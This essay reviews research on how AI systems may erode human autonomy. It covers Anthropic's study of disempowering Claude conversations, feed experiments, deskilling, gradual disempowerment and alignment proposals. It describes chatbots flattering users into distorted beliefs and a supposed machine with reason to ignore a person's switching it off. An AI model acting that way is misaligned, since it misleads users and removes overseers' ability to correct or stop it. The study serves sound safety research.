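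They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, or subtly pressure him to rank economic needs above the environment. Or he might be too busy to write to the planners himself, and send a letter drafted by the chatbot that misstates his view. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert doesn't count by itself.

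The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone's authentic values were, so they mostly measured disempowerment "potential", meaning that the conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They used language models to screen and grade 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. On a test set, over 95% of the models' grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe.

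Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The corresponding rates for values and actions were both between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives 1 in 6,000 for actions, and *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an unofficial summary, gives 1 in 2,100 for values.

Milder cases are more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. For values, "moderate" means that a user regularly asks the chatbot to judge right and wrong, and "severe" means that they systematically leave moral judgment to it. Users typically asked repeatedly for verdicts on a partner or on their own behaviour and accepted the confident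 answers they got, rarely under pressure from the chatbot.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages written by the chatbot to people they loved and regretted it at once, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted values in this sample. That is weak reassurance, because the method depends on people noticing the problem and saying so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed might not see a problem.

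Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. People may also have had fewer basic failures to report as the models improved, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the feedback.

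Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. They also rated conversations above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when conversations showed signs of distorted values or actions, which often included regret. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings could therefore reward it for taking over people's judgments.

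The researchers checked whether one of Anthropic's own reward models had this effect. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model didn't clearly encourage them but did little to prevent them.

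Anthropic says a chatbot's influence on such personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases, and often empowering. The study can't test that claim because it examined only harm. It also covers a single company's product and analyses each conversation separately. Most importantly for preference change, it has no record of what users valued beforehand, so it shows that some people let a chatbot make value judgments for them but not that their values change.

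Experiments come closer to showing whether AI systems change what people want, though most have not measured lasting values. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people became less willing to repair a real quarrel after talking to a flattering chatbot. They also cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025). Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological and social health.

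### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media provides better evidence of lasting change, because researchers can assign people to different feeds and compare the results. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment that gave active users of X either the platform's selection of posts or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the platform's selection made people use X more and made their political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

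This is evidence that an algorithmic feed can change opinions and that switching it off may not change them back. It doesn't show that the feed changed deeper values, and the lack of any effect on party loyalty suggests that some commitments are harder to change. Part of the lasting effect may have come from the accounts people followed. Users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to a chronological feed, which affected what they saw there.

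The kind of content a feed promotes also matters. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) compares experiments on Meta's platforms with a later experiment on X that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. The X experiment had stronger effects on how people felt about their political opponents. One possible reason is that it changed the ranking of a specific kind of post, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once.

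Ranking by engagement can also give people something other than what they say they want. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a study in which Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological feed for the same users. The engagement-based feed had more emotional posts and more attacks on other groups, though users didn't necessarily say they preferred these posts. That is some comfort, since it suggests that people's stated preferences hadn't simply shifted to match what the feed showed them.

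None of these experiments tests whether recommenders narrow people's tastes, either to make them easier to please or as a side effect. A large platform could find out. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix promoted particular categories, such as films or unscripted shows, to eight groups of about a million users each to measure how recommendations affect what people choose. After a similar experiment, researchers could restore everyone's normal recommendations and follow the groups for a year to see whether people still preferred the promoted category when it was no longer the easiest to find. They would also need to ask people what they had stopped enjoying, because they couldn't learn this from viewing records.

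## Dependence: losing skills and losing influence

Enfeeblement is the loss of human knowledge and ability through reliance on machines. It can affect one person, a profession or a whole civilisation. A viewer whose recommender shut down could probably still find something to watch, but a programmer who has never worked without an AI assistant might not manage a week's work if she lost it, even though what she wants has not changed.

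The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the largest version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He feared that people would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase that Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, takes up. Russell explained his reasoning in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. It runs roughly as follows:

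1. A civilisation keeps going only if each generation learns how to run it.
2. People have spent about a trillion person-years on this learning, because things would fall apart if they didn't.
3. Societies reward learning with grades, honours and Nobel prizes mostly because it is useful in this way.
4. Once machines can run everything, it will stop being useful.
5. So the rewards and the learning may decay quickly unless people act to keep them.

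Russell thinks curiosity could decay too. He points out that children who grow up alone in the wild don't write poetry or try to learn physics, and concludes that scientific curiosity comes from thousands of years of culture. He compares the future he fears to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except listen to one another's lectures. He would call such a future a disaster, as he would a nuclear war.

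Children who grow up without language are poor evidence about curiosity, because they also lack almost everything else. Most three-year-olds ask more questions than their parents can answer, without being taught to. Culture adds the patience and methods to work on one question for years, and Russell is more convincing about those. In a world without jobs, many people would still learn the guitar, but fewer would finish a degree in water engineering, even though people with that degree might be the first to notice if machines were running the waterworks badly.

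The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, adds in his introduction that children who never need to become competent may not know enough, as adults, to work out what they want the machines to do. Even perfectly obedient machines would then be of limited use to them.

Russell answers that people don't want to be enfeebled, so a machine that served their long-term preferences would sometimes refuse to help. It might decline to tie your shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child. But a parent refuses because the child will need to tie them later. An adult who will always have the machine won't need to, so the refusal makes sense only if she values the ability for its own sake or doubts that the machine will always be there.

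### Losing the ability to care

Rousse disagrees with Russell about what is most at risk. He thinks people could lose the capacity to care, by which he means being involved in the world in a way that makes some things matter more than others. He describes caring as a set of skills. People need to be receptive, so that something can strike them before they have worked out its use. They also need to put a vague unease into words that others can act on, commit themselves without a guarantee of success, make requests and promises, and repair things when a promise fails.

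All of these skills need practice, and a system that removes difficulties also removes chances to practise. A dating app lists possible partners, a chatbot drafts the awkward email, and a scheduling program makes the arrangements that colleagues used to make with one another. Rousse would like designers to ask whether their product supports this work or replaces it.

His account of receptivity is close to Le Cunff's fear about curiosity, that people would stop coming across things they hadn't been looking for. He is less persuasive about words. He mentions the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise mistreatment at work and organise against it, and argues that people who let AI draft their positions cut themselves off from this process. But most of the women who benefited from the phrase hadn't invented it. A man worn out from nursing his father might learn the term "respite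 care" from a chatbot and realise for the first time that he can ask for some. Borrowed words do harm when they don't fit and people use them anyway, as some Claude users did when they sent messages they immediately regretted.

Rousse offers a philosophical argument but no data. People can also care intensely about things they do badly or not at all, as many football fans do. So a loss of skill, which can at least be measured, need not bring a loss of interest.

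### Skill with the machine switched off

Someone who offloads a task to software may do badly on her first day without it but recover within days, once she is back in practice. People have long offloaded tasks to address books and calculators without much harm. Enfeeblement is more serious, because the skill is permanently lost or never formed. To tell the two apart, researchers have to take the AI away and test people, ideally more than once.

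Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether people who use AI learn a new skill in the first place. They asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

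Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Programmers who had it write the code averaged below 40%, while those who used it mainly to understand the ideas averaged 65% or more. But each group had only a few people, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the AI users might have caught up after a month in a job that used the library.

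For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In an exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group. The tutoring group did about as well as the book group, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't leave pupils better at maths.

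Other AI tutors have done better. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor that led them through the material step by step. Tests taken right after each lesson showed that they learned more than twice as much from the tutor, usually in less time. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) describes a six-week after-school programme that De Simone and colleagues ran in Nigeria for the World Bank. Pupils used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance, and their scores on a combined test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with other pupils. The other pupils had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may come from the extra teaching.

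The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from four Polish hospitals and clinics, where 19 experienced doctors began using software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers only examinations that the doctors carried out without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

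A fall of six percentage points matters to the patients whose growths the doctors missed, but the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations even with the software switched on, a lower rate than before they had it. Either their skill had fallen so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed, such as which patients came in. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, so deskilling remains a reasonable explanation. The study can't show how long any deskilling lasts, because nobody permanently removed the software and retested the doctors.

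If deskilling is the cause, a hospital could require its doctors to do some examinations unaided, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand. But if the software helps at all, doctors are slightly more likely to miss something when they work without it, and the hospital accepts this risk to preserve a skill it hopes never to need. A less careful hospital would not require the practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in training. Firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so the skill can start to disappear before the machines are good enough to replace it.

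### When play and art don't pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom considered an extreme case of this kind of pressure. He imagined software minds that can copy and alter themselves. Those that put more of their resources into making copies become more common. Jokes, games, art, parties and research done for pleasure all use resources that could have gone into making copies.

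According to Bostrom, people enjoy activities such as dancing and storytelling partly because they once helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Someone who can dance all night or tell a good story shows others that she is healthy and clever. Software minds might prove their quality much more easily, perhaps by letting a buyer inspect them. The activities would then have no competitive use, and minds that worked all the time would gradually replace minds that didn't, even if nobody disliked art or wanted to abolish it. In a worse version, minds hand over one function after another to specialised programs until nothing conscious remains. Bostrom later called such a future a "Disneyland with no children", as Kulveit and colleagues note.

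As a simplified example, suppose everyone earns 10% a year on their wealth. Workaholics reinvest all their returns, while artists spend half of theirs on things they enjoy, so the artists' wealth grows by 5% a year. The workaholics start with 1% of all wealth.

| Years | Artists' wealth (1 at the start) | Artists' share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 11 | 91% |
| 100 | 132 | 49% |
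| 150 | 1,508 | 8% |
| 200 | 17,293 | 1% |

The artists' share of the economy has shrunk to almost nothing, yet they are thousands of times richer than when they began. If the law protects their property, they can go on painting. They are in danger if the workaholics outbid them for something scarce, such as land or energy, or use their wealth to change the law.

If the economy kept changing, competition would preserve some exploration, but only the profitable kind, much as the gold-mining machine searches for new seams and not for proofs about prime numbers.

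Bostrom thought that only a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order, could reliably prevent this outcome. It might be a democratic world government or a machine, and it could tax the workaholics or forbid certain kinds of mind. But it would have to be strong enough to overrule everyone, so people might save their art and play by accepting the kind of master that Sparrow warned about.

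### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming software minds or centuries of selection. They argue that economies, cultures and states have given people some of what they want partly because people steer these systems deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people, which gives them an incentive to keep people fed, educated and fairly willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people matters more than deliberate steering, and is harder to appreciate because nobody has lived in a society without it. They expect gradual disempowerment when AI removes the need.

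People influence what the economy produces through their work and spending. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for more than a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. If AI can do almost all mental work better than people can, there may be few tasks left for them to move to, and people who can't earn have less say in what the economy produces.

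Firms would make this change one decision at a time. A company that has a person check every purchase will lose business to a faster one that doesn't. Software costs little to copy, while a human expert takes years to train, and the employer must pay payroll taxes and at least the minimum wage. In one simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who judged by the early years would think the worry was foolish. The woman in the earlier example also saw her life improve before the machine took away the last of her free exploration.

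Culture has depended on people to carry its ideas and customs. A movement that starves its members will eventually have none left, and this has limited how far harmful ideologies can go, though it has never prevented them. AI systems can now write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, so an idea might thrive because machines pass it on easily, whether or not it benefits people.

The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and developers trained later models on text that included these posts. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in a model from another company. But the character first spread because people found it funny or alarming and wanted to show their friends, and the authors agree that it did little harm.

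Human art could even flourish while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible future to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before and produce remarkable work, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in. An artist in that position keeps her creativity and, in most senses, her freedom, but loses the chance to change how other people live through her work.

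States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive government, and the paper adds that states paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted capable workers and motivated armies. Governments funded by oil can often listen less to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but such a government might have police and weapons that don't need human operators.

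These systems may not be able to correct one another. If machines take the jobs, the state can pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. It would therefore matter more that the state acts in their interest. Companies that profit from AI would also have the money to lobby that state and influence public opinion. The paper makes a further point about competition between countries, which the political scientists MacInnes and colleagues had already put more bluntly: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

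The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't get food, land or energy. The artists in the table experienced relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment could kill everyone, and the authors think this is plausible. For it to happen, people's share of wealth would have to fall, and property rights and welfare payments would have to fail as well. The paper gives reasons why they might fail, but much less evidence than it gives for the earlier steps.

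### Could owners and voters keep control?

If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still decide what the economy is for. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a general form of this argument in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). In his version, people who begin with most of the world's resources and have AI as capable as anyone else's should be able to keep their share of influence, because their AI can use any plan a rival might use to gain it. Christiano treated this as an assumption worth testing and listed many ways it might fail.

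Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when the economy is growing fast. His example is England's landed aristocrats, who were in a very strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison isn't close, because the entrepreneurs worked for themselves, while an aligned AI would work for its owner. A better one might be a rich family whose fund managers make every decision. The family stays rich as long as the managers are loyal or someone in the family can tell when they aren't. If nobody in the family has read a balance sheet for three generations, there may be no one left who can tell. Keeping control through ownership therefore depends on some owners keeping their skills.

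Ownership also doesn't protect people who own very little. If shareholders keep control and wages disappear, most of the population will live on what the shareholders or the government choose to give them. Humans would still be in charge, but most people would depend on others as Nora depends on her husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*.

Voters could try to prevent this by taxing AI companies and making a basic income a legal right while politicians still need voters' support. Norway is an encouraging precedent, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another, since they don't work or serve in the army, yet few governments risk angering them. Both examples suggest that people can keep their influence without being economically necessary, at least where institutions are already sound.

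A defender of the paper could answer that pensioners vote in countries whose officials, police and soldiers are still human, and whose workers expect to grow old. It is hard to know how much influence they would keep if none of that were true. Voters would also face competition from other countries, because a country that taxed AI heavily or insisted on human officials might fall behind one that didn't.

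History also gives reason to doubt that being needed protects people much. Plantation owners in the American South needed their slaves' labour and treated them abominably. Being needed helps people who can refuse to work, leave or organise, but slaves who tried any of these risked being killed. This suggests that the right to organise and the ability to resist matter as much as economic usefulness, and a government can protect or destroy both before AI takes anyone's job. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while depending on people, so this example doesn't refute their argument.

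The paper's most distinctive reply is that aligning each AI system with its user isn't enough. If every company's AI lobbied faithfully for the rules that suit that company, each owner would get what he asked for, but all of them might end up with weaker courts and dirtier air than they wanted. This is a familiar failure of collective action, and AI might make it happen faster. But AI might also make agreements easier to reach, if people had AI delegates that could bargain for them and warn them where things were heading. The paper proposes such delegates, along with higher taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight. It predicts that limits on AI's influence will mostly buy time, and says that nobody yet has a convincing plan.

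### How experts rated the loss

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey as a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then change their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, specialists in AI risk rated 24 dangers. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or global democratic collapse. Of the 272 participants, 127 said that loss of human agency and autonomy was within their expertise.

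This risk wasn't among the five with the highest average severity, all of which scored at least 3.44 out of 5. If companies and governments take practical and affordable precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2030 is between 5% and 10%. Five risks were above 10% in that scenario, including weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment.

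The experts' written comments describe very different outcomes, so an average of their answers isn't a forecast of any one event. One expected a rise in suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. Another mentioned gradual disempowerment and value lock-in, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with precautions. A third thought the subject would be neglected for the next five years, even though people might still be able to prevent the worst in that time, before they came to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch off.

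The panel may also have been unusually worried. Participants rated only risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a still higher estimate, a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. There is no record of past cases against which to check either figure. The ratings are better evidence of how specialists rank this danger against others, though the five-year limit counts against a process that most of its theorists expect to be slow.

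The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms, but not loss of skill, curiosity or purpose. If a country's people lived comfortably but had given up learning anything difficult, the harm could therefore be rated negligible on all ten.

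## Can these values be built into an AI system?

A developer who wanted an AI system to protect curiosity, creativity and freedom would need to give it a goal other than raising exam marks or watch time. Researchers and companies have tried using preferences learned from people's behaviour, a measure of how much a person can affect the future, a fuller account of what people value, and written principles.

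Three cases help compare these proposals. Ines still wants a program to decide everything for her. Jonas is in despair and about to harm himself. Vera wants to buy every flat in her building and let them to tourists, which is legal but would force out the neighbours who rent there. A good system would presumably help Ines without leaving her helpless, keep Jonas safe without treating every adult as a patient, and take some account of Vera's neighbours.

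### Machines that aren't sure what people want

In what Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine treats it as complete. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport and then hears that her child is in hospital. She no longer wants to go to the airport, but a car built on the standard model has no other objective.

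Russell's alternative has three principles, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to his ideas. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers call this an assistance game, because the person and the machine work for the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

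Behaviour here includes speech, books, films and even an annoyed silence. The AI system begins with a rough idea of what people in general want and revises it while watching one person. Russell's example is a man taking money from a cash machine. If he steps back and then makes another withdrawal, he may be trying to get round the withdrawal limit, and if somebody is filming him, he is probably an actor.

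A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose Ines's program estimates an 80% chance that she would like it to accept a job offer for her. She would gain 10 units of value from accepting if the program is right and lose 30 if it is wrong, and she would lose 1 by being interrupted with a question. If she thinks before she answers, the program can rely on her to stop a mistake.

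| Situation | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, and she answers carefully | 2 | 7 |
| 99% sure, and she answers carefully | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| 80% sure, and she says yes to everything | 2 | 1 |

The program should ask in the first case. In the second, its confidence in the answer is so high that a question isn't worth her time. In the third, its confidence is no higher than before, but asking is no use because she will approve whatever it suggests. The program therefore has the least reason to consult the person who most needs a chance to reconsider.

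Russell's answer to enfeeblement is that people don't want it. In an assistance game, this is only a guess about Ines, and her behaviour can overturn it. Suppose the program starts with odds of 9 to 1 that she wants to keep making her own decisions, and that she is twice as likely to press "accept" if she doesn't want to. After she has pressed it ten times, the odds are 9 to 1,024. The program could avoid this conclusion by treating her clicks as tiredness, but then it needs a theory of when her behaviour shows what she wants.

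Ines might also tell the program that she wants it to decide everything. A developer could still add a rule against enfeeblement that no evidence can override. The rule might be a good one, but it would come from the developer and not from Ines's preferences. The program also influences the behaviour it learns from, so it may find evidence for tastes that it helped to create.

The proposal's other main attraction is Russell's argument that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off, because anyone who reaches for the switch has probably noticed that it is about to do something they won't like. But if Jonas switches off a program that is trying to get him help, his action is weak evidence of what he would want next week. A machine that took this into account would have a reason to keep running. That might save Jonas. But the machine would then be ignoring the switch whenever it gave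 its own estimate of what someone wants more weight than his decision, which is close to what Russell wants to prevent.

Vera's case raises the difficulty of whose preferences count. A machine that serves only her will help her buy the flats more efficiently as it learns more about her. If it serves everybody, it has to weigh her profit against her neighbours' homes, and being uncertain about preferences doesn't give it a way to do that.

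### Counting the futures a person can reach

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that an assistant should increase a person's ability to reach whatever goal she has, instead of guessing at the goal. In their example, a robot controls several doors and a person wants to get through door C. A robot that infers her goal might wrongly conclude that she wants B, while one that increases her options opens both B and C. It has no reason to open door A, which is too small for her, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

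The quantity they wanted to increase is called empowerment, and comes from work by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of H(future states) − H(future states once the actions are known)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, counted here in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The formula gives a person's empowerment, which is the most that knowing her actions could reduce uncertainty about what happens next. If her actions make no difference to what happens, her empowerment is zero.

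Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. Her choice of door determines which room she ends up in, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If she ended up in a random room whichever door she chose, her empowerment would be 0.

Now a builder adds doors to twelve empty broom cupboards. The woman can reach 16 places instead of 4, so her empowerment doubles from 2 bits to 4, but she is no freer in any way she cares about. If the builder then bricks up the room where her daughter is sleeping, she can still reach 15 places and has about 3.9 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would accept the two changes together, because they leave her with more than the original 2 bits.

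The measure has a similar problem with curiosity, since a library and an equally large collection of books of random letters might offer the same number of distinguishable books. It does capture part of freedom, because it counts options that a person doesn't currently want, as Berlin thought a theory of freedom should. But it can't distinguish options worth having from trivial ones unless somebody decides which differences between states count, and that decision requires the value judgments the method was supposed to avoid.

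### Landing a spacecraft and making soup

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. These are the results from 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
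|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal was faster when the assistant had a short and accurate list of possibilities. Without one, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. The empowerment assistant would have cleared the block because it was in the way, so the researchers suggest combining the two methods.

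They then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots that could override the controls. Neither copilot could see the flags. One had an extra reward based on a quick substitute for empowerment, which measured how widely the lander's final positions varied when the program tried random moves. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with this copilot and 17% with the other.

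The copilot helped mostly by steadying the craft, and players said this gave them less control over the side thrusters. They still rated their control higher with the copilot (4.7 out of 7) than without it (3.6), though the difference wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Taking over part of a task can apparently help someone do the part she cares about, as stabilisers help a cyclist steer where she wants by taking over some of the balancing.

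When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, which was the point of the game. Hovering kept the craft free to go anywhere and landing would have ended that, so the copilot had no incentive to let the player land.

Many of the things people most value, such as choosing a career, finishing a novel or marrying someone, close off alternatives, and people do them partly because they are tired of keeping the alternatives open. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) gives the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer go wherever they like on holiday, and warns that an assistant shouldn't prevent them from having the child.

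Their own method uses what they call effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect the future given how she actually behaves, rather than how much they could if she acted to have the most influence. The assistant learns from experience to estimate the total of this influence over time, with later moments counting for less.

They tested it on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in awkward kitchens. In a cramped kitchen, teams scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a partner that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then add one itself, even though a different pot was nearly full. But the human cooks were simulated, so these scores don't show that real people would find the assistant helpful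 or feel free while working with it.

The paper also proves that, under some conditions, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average level of success at whatever the person is trying to do. One condition is that her possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. In the hallway, she would be as likely to want a broom cupboard as her daughter's room. The theorem therefore covers a case where every option might matter, and is much less informative about a world full of options that nobody wants.

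Effective empowerment solves part of the cupboard problem. If the woman divides her time equally among the four rooms and never opens a cupboard, the cupboards add nothing to her score. But an option she has never used, such as leaving her job, also adds nothing, and many people would count losing the right to leave as a loss of freedom.

Ines, who presses "accept" every time, has an effective empowerment of zero in her decisions, because an action that never varies gives no information about the future. An assistant that maximised her effective empowerment would have a reason to get her to choose again. It might offer her real alternatives, or give advice so bad that she started to refuse it.

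*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. A model estimates how predictable the next stretch of code is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch that is predictable enough to pass a set threshold. It then stops, so the programmer doesn't have to write the routine code but still makes the design decisions.

This division of labour would suit Ines quite well, since the program could renew her insurance and leave the job offer to her. But predictability is only a rough guide to what matters. Even if a friend could predict with near certainty that Ines will forgive her brother, she still has to do it herself. The predictable lines may also be the ones a beginner most needs to practise.

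An empowerment assistant would try to protect Jonas, because a dead person has no options. For the same reason, it would oppose a mountaineer's dangerous climb and a dying patient's refusal of another month of treatment. It would be right about Jonas, but without considering what distinguishes his case from theirs, such as whether he is thinking clearly or would be glad next month that someone had stopped him.

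Vera's case is harder for this approach, because one person's options often depend on another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this on a grid that an assistant and its user shared with a bystander. The paper reports that when the assistant was highly capable, how often the bystander lost influence depended strongly on the assistant's objective. In a condition where the assistant could intervene directly, an assistant maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander at a rate of 27%. It had no reason to freeze the bystander, since its calculations already assumed that the bystander would wander about. One way of disempowering the bystander appeared when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal.

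A designer could ask the assistant to maximise the sum of everyone's empowerment. Because empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options a person has, an extra option adds more to the total when it goes to someone who has few. If Vera's purchases take her from 1,000 options to 2,000, she gains one bit. If ten neighbours each go from four options to two, they lose ten bits between them, so the assistant should advise against the deal. That seems sensible, but it depends on how the designer counts options, and counting trivial ones could hide the neighbours' loss. Myers and colleagues point out that anybody could reverse the sign of the objective and build a machine to reduce an opponent's empowerment.

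### Reasons, values and roles

Preferences and empowerment both leave out why somebody chooses one thing over another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that this is a serious omission. Love, duty or fear might lead a woman to visit her mother instead of going to a concert, and she would rank the two evenings the same way in each case. An assistant that knew only the ranking couldn't tell whether to book her train or help her say no to her mother.

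Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always rank their options. Ines may value both an easy life and a self-directed one and have no common scale for comparing them. If a program assigns each a number, it imposes a ranking that she hasn't made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit a social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate.

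People already use roles in this way. A good personal assistant books flights without asking but doesn't accept a job on her employer's behalf. A pharmacist will sell a man painkillers, but not if he seems about to take them all. An estate agent may help Vera buy the flats but shouldn't lie to her tenants. These norms are far more precise than "maximise preferences", and people developed them without first deciding whether hedonism is true.

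However, the norms for a chatbot that acts as both tutor and confidant are still unsettled. Existing roles can also be bad. If a tutor's role is to raise exam marks, software that performs it perfectly will still leave out the pupil's questions about negative numbers.

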